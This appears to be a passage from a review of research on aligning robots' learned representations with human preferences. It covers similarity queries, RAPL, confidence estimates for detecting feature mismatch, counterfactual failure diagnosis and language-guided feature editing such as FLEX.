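The researchers also tried pre-training the network to predict which of two trajectories simulated people prefer, which produces an embedding as a by-product. Surprisingly, a random embedding from a network with no pre-training was often better. Their explanation is that preference training can teach features that merely correlate with what people want, and that starting from the wrong features is worse than starting from none. This casts doubt on the idea that a good representation will emerge from ordinary task feedback.

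In a user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity queries about the simulated arm, and the researchers pooled the answers. The resulting embedding was twice as predictive of the true features as a random one. It also helped the robot learn each user's preferences, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. The embedding worked about equally well for a user whose own similarity answers were left out, so a household might be able to rely largely on other people's answers.

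Several things may explain the smaller gain. Some users judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle, and some had trouble when two trajectories were alike in one feature but different in another. The study also used only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and the researchers explained both to the users beforehand. They admit that they "almost 'engineered'" the representation they were trying to recover. A thousand answers is a lot for two features that an expert could teach with a few traces. Similarity queries therefore make the most sense when the features are hard to name or when many users can share the work.

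### From known positions to camera images

Feature traces and similarity queries both relied on known positions for the robot and objects, but Tian and colleagues worked with camera images. Their method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), starts with a network pre-trained on photographs and retrains only the last layer, which reduces each image to 32 numbers. A person ranks three videos by preference, and training moves the best video closer to the second-best than to the worst.

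RAPL then compares a video of the robot's behaviour with a video of a demonstration that the person likes. It uses optimal transport, which matches the frames of the two videos to minimise the total distance between their embeddings. The reward is higher when that distance is smaller.

With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded at pushing objects together about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. Predicting the reward directly succeeded only about 10% of the time. RAPL still reached about 45% with 25 rankings. The learned reward also worked on a different model of robot arm.

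The comparison somewhat favors RAPL, which used ten expert demonstrations in addition to the rankings. But those demonstrations can't explain the whole gap, because other image networks, used with the same kind of reward but no human rankings, also stayed at around 10%.

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) moved from simulated users to real people and a real robot. The robot had to pick up a bag of chips without crushing it, pick up a cup, and place a fork in a bowl. They trained RAPL on 20 human rankings, used it to generate many artificial ones, and adjusted the robot's existing behaviour to fit those. This cut the human preference data needed to a fifth. The reduction matters in practice because collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day.

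RAPL's success with preference rankings is compatible with the finding that preference pre-training is often worse than no pre-training. RAPL learned a representation from one preference and used it for that same preference, whereas the similarity study tested representations on new preferences. An embedding learned from a person's preference for keeping objects together may be of little use once the person wants them apart, so a robot that must serve several people or purposes probably also needs input about similarity.

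### Graphs

A graph represents a task as things and the connections between them. Examples include knowledge graphs; hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller ones; and Bayesian networks, which record the dependencies between variables.

People can read a graph and check how changing one part of it affects the robot's behaviour. A knowledge graph can also help a robot interpret an ambiguous command. But somebody has to specify the contents, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of objects, from 45 pairs for ten objects to 4,950 for a hundred. If one step in a task network fails, the graph may not contain what the robot needs to recover. Newer methods learn embeddings of graphs, which takes less manual work but makes the representation less readable.

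### Measured comparisons

Bobu and colleagues compare the kinds directly using three studies that measured how far a robot's representation, or a reward built on it, was from the human one. None of the studies included graph representations.

| Compared with identity | Result |
|---|---|
| Supervised embedding (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2022) | Up to 60% better alignment |
| Feature set taught with traces (the 2022 study) | A third of the error with good features, about the same error with noisy ones |
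| Supervised embedding (the similarity study) | Better in most cases, but poor with too little human input |
| Unsupervised embedding (the similarity study) | Better in the simple grid, equal or slightly worse on the arm |

The results fit the claim that structure helps when it is right and can hurt when it is wrong, but they are weak evidence for a general ranking of the four kinds of representation. All three studies share at least one author with the review. In the trace and similarity studies, the experimenters also chose the "true" human features and wrote them as formulas, such as a penalty that begins 30 centimetres from the laptop. The scores therefore measure how well a robot recovered the experimenters' description of what people care about, and real users may care about other things.

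The comparisons also tested identity representations with little data, where they are weakest. In the trace study, the robot learning from raw observations had at most 30 demonstrations. All three studies predate models trained on as much data as Robometer, so they don't show how much of the advantage of taught features would remain against such a model.

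## How a robot can notice a mismatch and repair it

Ideally, a robot would recognise that it lacks a feature the person cares about before it learned the wrong thing.

### Low confidence as a warning

In the noisily rational model, β measures how closely a person's choices follow her reward. Roboticists usually fix it in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot estimate β together with the reward weights. If the robot's features cover what the person cares about, some set of weights makes her behaviour look sensible, and β comes out high. Otherwise, her behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, and β comes out low.

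The effect is easiest to see with the weights held fixed. Suppose they give three trajectories rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the person picks the one worth 0. At β = 0, that choice has a probability of 1/3. At β = 2, the probability is

$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^2 + e^4} = \frac{1}{1 + 7.39 + 54.60} \approx 0.016$$

The evidence therefore favours β = 0 by 21 to 1. A robot that initially considered the two values equally likely would now be 95% sure that β = 0.

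But the person may have slipped. Someone with β = 2 picks the worst of these three trajectories about once in 63 choices. More choices would help to distinguish a slip from β = 0. Each choice of the best trajectory favours β = 2 by 2.6 to 1, so four of them would outweigh the slip. A second choice of the worst would raise the odds for β = 0 to 441 to 1. A robot that must respond to a single push on its arm can't wait for more choices.

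In practice the weights aren't fixed, and the robot may be able to explain a surprising choice by changing them. In this example, reversing the weights would make the chosen trajectory the best one. So the robot should lose confidence only if no weights fit. (For this to work, the overall size of the weights must be fixed, since only the product of β and reward matters.) The robot that knew only path length would have noticed nothing wrong when the person took a detour around the laptop, because a preference for long paths explains the detour.

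### Judging a push on the arm

Estimating β and the weights together is too slow while a robot is moving. For physical corrections, Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut that compares the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the strength of the assumption that people avoid effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table. A person who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down and wastes little effort. A person who wants the cup upright twists the arm and happens to lower the cup slightly, and the robot can't account for most of her effort. If the smallest sufficient push has size 1, a push of size 3 gives 1/38 of the confidence that a push of size 1.1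 gives.

The robot converts this estimate into a probability that its features explain the correction, using examples for which the researchers knew the answer. It then scales its learning by that probability, from ignoring the correction at 0 to updating its weights as usual at 1.

Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm with four tasks. In two tasks, participants corrected something that the robot had no feature for, and estimating confidence brought the robot's final behaviour significantly closer to the intended behaviour than a fixed β did. In the other two, the methods performed equally well. Participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or at doing the task as they wanted. This is to be expected, since ignoring a correction prevents false learning but doesn't teach the robot what the person meant.

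### When confidence is misleading

The May 2022 paper *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* describes two cases that are harder than an ordinary slip. In the first, the robot has the relevant feature but may have learned it badly, for example because the person's teaching covered only part of the table. It should then ask for more data on that feature instead of learning a new one. In the second, the robot lacks the feature, but a different one happens to fit, so its confidence stays high.

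Something close to each case had already occurred in the 2020 experiments, where twelve people guided an arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The formula for the table feature didn't match this behavior. It added up the distance along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration would have dropped the cup to table height at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and the robot found the right weights clearly only after combining all twelve.

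The researchers also asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some demonstrations also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot wrongly attributed them to the laptop with high confidence. Demonstrations that passed near the laptop still produced low confidence, so varied input can expose the error.

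Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this problem gets worse as robots become able to represent more rewards. A flexible model can fit almost any single demonstration, so it takes a large and varied set to show that no one reward explains them all. Low confidence is therefore more useful as a sign of a mismatch in robots with a few fixed features than in the large networks that now dominate robot learning.

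For neural networks, a common alternative is to train several in the same way and check whether they disagree. Disagreement suggests that the situation is unlike anything in the training data. Agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake. For example, if the laptop was always on the left in the training data, the networks may all have learned to keep right.

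Once a robot detects a mismatch, it can discard the input, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask for help, but only asking for help can repair the representation.

### Letting people find the fault

People could also look for the mismatch themselves. The May 2022 paper suggests that before a robot starts work, it should show its user how it has interpreted the task, through simulated behaviour or a description in words. The user could then correct a misunderstanding before it did any harm.

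However, people may not be able to tell why a robot failed just by watching it. In a pilot for *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023), five people watched a simulated robot arm fail and tried to identify the cause, and none did better than chance. If a robot that has only handled ceramic and metal mugs crashes into a coffee table while carrying a glass one, a user is likely to blame the table rather than the unfamiliar mug.

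Their method gives the user something to compare the failure with:

1. The user watches the robot fail and demonstrates the correct behaviour once.
2. A program searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as she did. It might find that the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug.
3. The user sees this counterfactual and says whether the changed property should matter for the task.
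4. If she says it shouldn't, the program makes copies of her demonstration with other materials, and the robot trains on them.

Twenty people tried this on 12 tasks in three simulated environments, the most complex of which had 29 shapes and 81 colours. Counterfactuals made them significantly better at identifying what caused the failure, with the largest gain in the most complex environment. More accurate answers also made retraining more efficient.

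In some tasks the changed property mattered. For example, the instruction might be to go to the blue object, while the counterfactual showed the robot succeeding with a red one. Participants correctly rejected such changes 79% of the time. A household robot would need a much higher rate, because each mistake could train it to ignore something its user cares about.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a list of properties that can vary and a way to edit them in an image. So the method can identify which listed property the robot is wrongly reacting to, but it can't discover one that isn't on the list. The tests also used ideal demonstrations generated by a program, whereas a real user would have to supply her own.

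### Language as a source of features

The workshop asked whether language is "the" interface for communicating with robots. Large language models made this easier to test because they can turn a sentence into a list of things that probably matter. An early example is *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (2024), by Andi Peng, Ilia Sucholutsky and colleagues, in which a language model uses a description of the task to select what the robot should represent. Bobu was not an author, but she joined several members of the team on the follow-up work.

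One follow-up, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with people who give the same instruction but want different things. It used a language model to infer what each person cared about from differences in people's behaviour. The model could also ask when it was unsure. The team tested the approach in simulation, with users and on a real Spot robot. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed ALGAE, a method that uses language to add features the robot lacks.

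A robot that only adds features ends up with too many. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) therefore allow three kinds of edit. Suppose a robot represents its distance from its goal and from the fridge, and its user says "Don't burn yourself on the stove." Their system, FLEX, can add distance from the stove, generalise it to distance from any heat source, and mask the fridge so it no longer affects the reward. A language model writes each new feature as a short program that computes a number from the positions of objects. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

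In seven simulated navigation scenarios covering every combination of the three edits, FLEX earned between 0.91 and 1.00 of the possible reward. A method that listed every feature it could generate and then masked some of them earned between 0.43 and 1.00. A language model that rewrote the list freely earned between 0.64 and 0.99, with its lowest score in the simplest scenario, where it only had to add one feature.

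Individual edits were less reliable. When each edit was tested separately, adding went wrong in 8.6% of 105 trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one mistake. The high rewards suggest that many of these mistakes do little harm.

The researchers also tested sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between corrections. A robot carrying coffee might first have to avoid a laptop and later a phone, so it had to learn to avoid electronics in general. FLEX usually learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

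Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. Between FLEX and the list-and-mask method, only the difference in understanding intent was significant. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward, although nobody corrected the real arm while it was moving.

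FLEX also uses a sentence such as "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" only to identify which features matter, and ignores what it implies about their weights. *Masked IRL* (2025), by Minyoung Hwang, Bobu and colleagues, instead uses a language model to resolve ambiguities in the reward by using demonstrations and language together. Two other papers address changing situations. *GIFT* (2026), by Fin Amin, Nathaniel Dennler and Bobu, is about generalising a person's intent to new situations. *Context Matters* (2025), by Alexandra Forsey-Smerek, Julie Shah and Bobu, proposes "calibrated features" for rewards that depend on context. For example, a stove matters more when it is hot.

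### Asking about what a person neglected

Even a robot with all the right features can learn the wrong reward if the person's demonstrations don't show how to treat one of them. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at widely varying distances, although she would like the robot to keep clear of it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β:

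$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here τ is a trajectory, φ_i the value of feature i, θ_i its weight in the person's reward, and β_i how consistently she attended to it. Only the product of β_i and θ_i affects her behaviour, so the robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether she doesn't care about the laptop (θ_i near zero) or was busy with the cup (β_i near zero).

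The robot can at least identify the features for which this question arises. Suppose that three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 40 and 70 centimetres, with the cup tilted by 1, 2 and 3 degrees. The variances are 900 and 1, but the units differ, so the robot compares each variance with those from simulations in which a demonstrator either attends to that feature or ignores it. If the demonstrator seems to have ignored distance from the laptop, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from these, it gives high β to the feature it asked about and low β to the others.

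In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot arm that had learned too little about distance from people or from the laptop. Before giving three more demonstrations, participants heard which feature the robot was uncertain about, watched it carry out the task, or received no guidance. Telling participants the feature improved the reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test trajectories. The other two conditions made it slightly worse, by 0.016 and 0.018. People who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem, as in the pilot by Peng and colleagues.

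The improvement was small and depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special β values, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used these values, the differences were no longer significant. Asking still has a purpose, because it gives the robot a reason to assume the person attended to a particular feature. But the study doesn't show that the demonstrations themselves were much more informative. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and participants were split over which method they preferred.

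In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, discards its beliefs about neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then focuses its questions on the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13% on average after five questions, and by up to 30.8% in one case. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and an explanation of what to attend to each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

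In simulation, though, the benefit of explanations sometimes faded as the questions continued, because answers focused on one feature didn't indicate how to balance it against the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the feature. In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was underspecified, so the results don't show what happens when it asks about the wrong one.

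### Common preferences and personal ones

Language models can easily suggest candidate features, but these may reflect what people usually care about rather than what a particular user cares about. There is fairly strong evidence that language models help with common preferences. FLEX did well at avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. In simulations for *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a language model helped the robot ignore an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, and ask about the laptop and the person instead.

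That second test favoured the language model, because the simulated user gave the four extra objects no weight. The model's instructions were to identify what "a typical human would consider necessary" and leave out anything doubtful. If a real user cared about the bowl, perhaps because it was an heirloom, the model would probably remove it before the robot could ask. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter. This would help only if the language model had not already removed the feature the user cared about.

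Lee and colleagues write that their system's reliance on common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences. One reason may be that the system, FLEX, generalises using listed properties of objects, such as "electronic" or "wooden", which are unlikely to include that a mug was a gift. Generalising can also go too far, since someone who worries about the robot carrying coffee near her work laptop may not mind it carrying coffee near an old calculator.

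None of the user studies of FLEX or of the two questioning methods tested this, because the researchers told participants what to want. Doing so let them score the results against a known reward, but it removed the differences between people that motivated representation alignment. Asking the person, as in the 2024 work on preferences, seems the most promising remedy, provided the robot can tell when common sense is a poor guide to what that person wants.

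### Teaching in both directions

Most of these methods treat the person's representation as the standard and correct the robot's to match it. But people overlook things too, like the drivers who ignored ice. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* calls for the person to teach the robot what matters and for the robot to show her what it has learned. Bobu and colleagues also raise the possibility that the robot could teach her about the task. The two could then keep correcting each other until they shared a representation.

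Researchers have tested parts of this exchange. A person can learn what her robot is reacting to from counterfactuals, and what it is uncertain about from Merker and colleagues' questions. Both are meant to help her teach the robot better. The researchers did not test whether she came to see the task differently, or whether her representation and the robot's became more similar. Testing either would require measuring her representation before and after, which is difficult because nobody can observe it directly.

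One of the FLEX test sequences begins with a user who wrongly believes that a bowl is relevant and tells the robot to go near it. The robot adds the bowl to its representation, and a later correction has to undo the mistake. A robot that could teach as well as learn might have asked the user why the bowl mattered.
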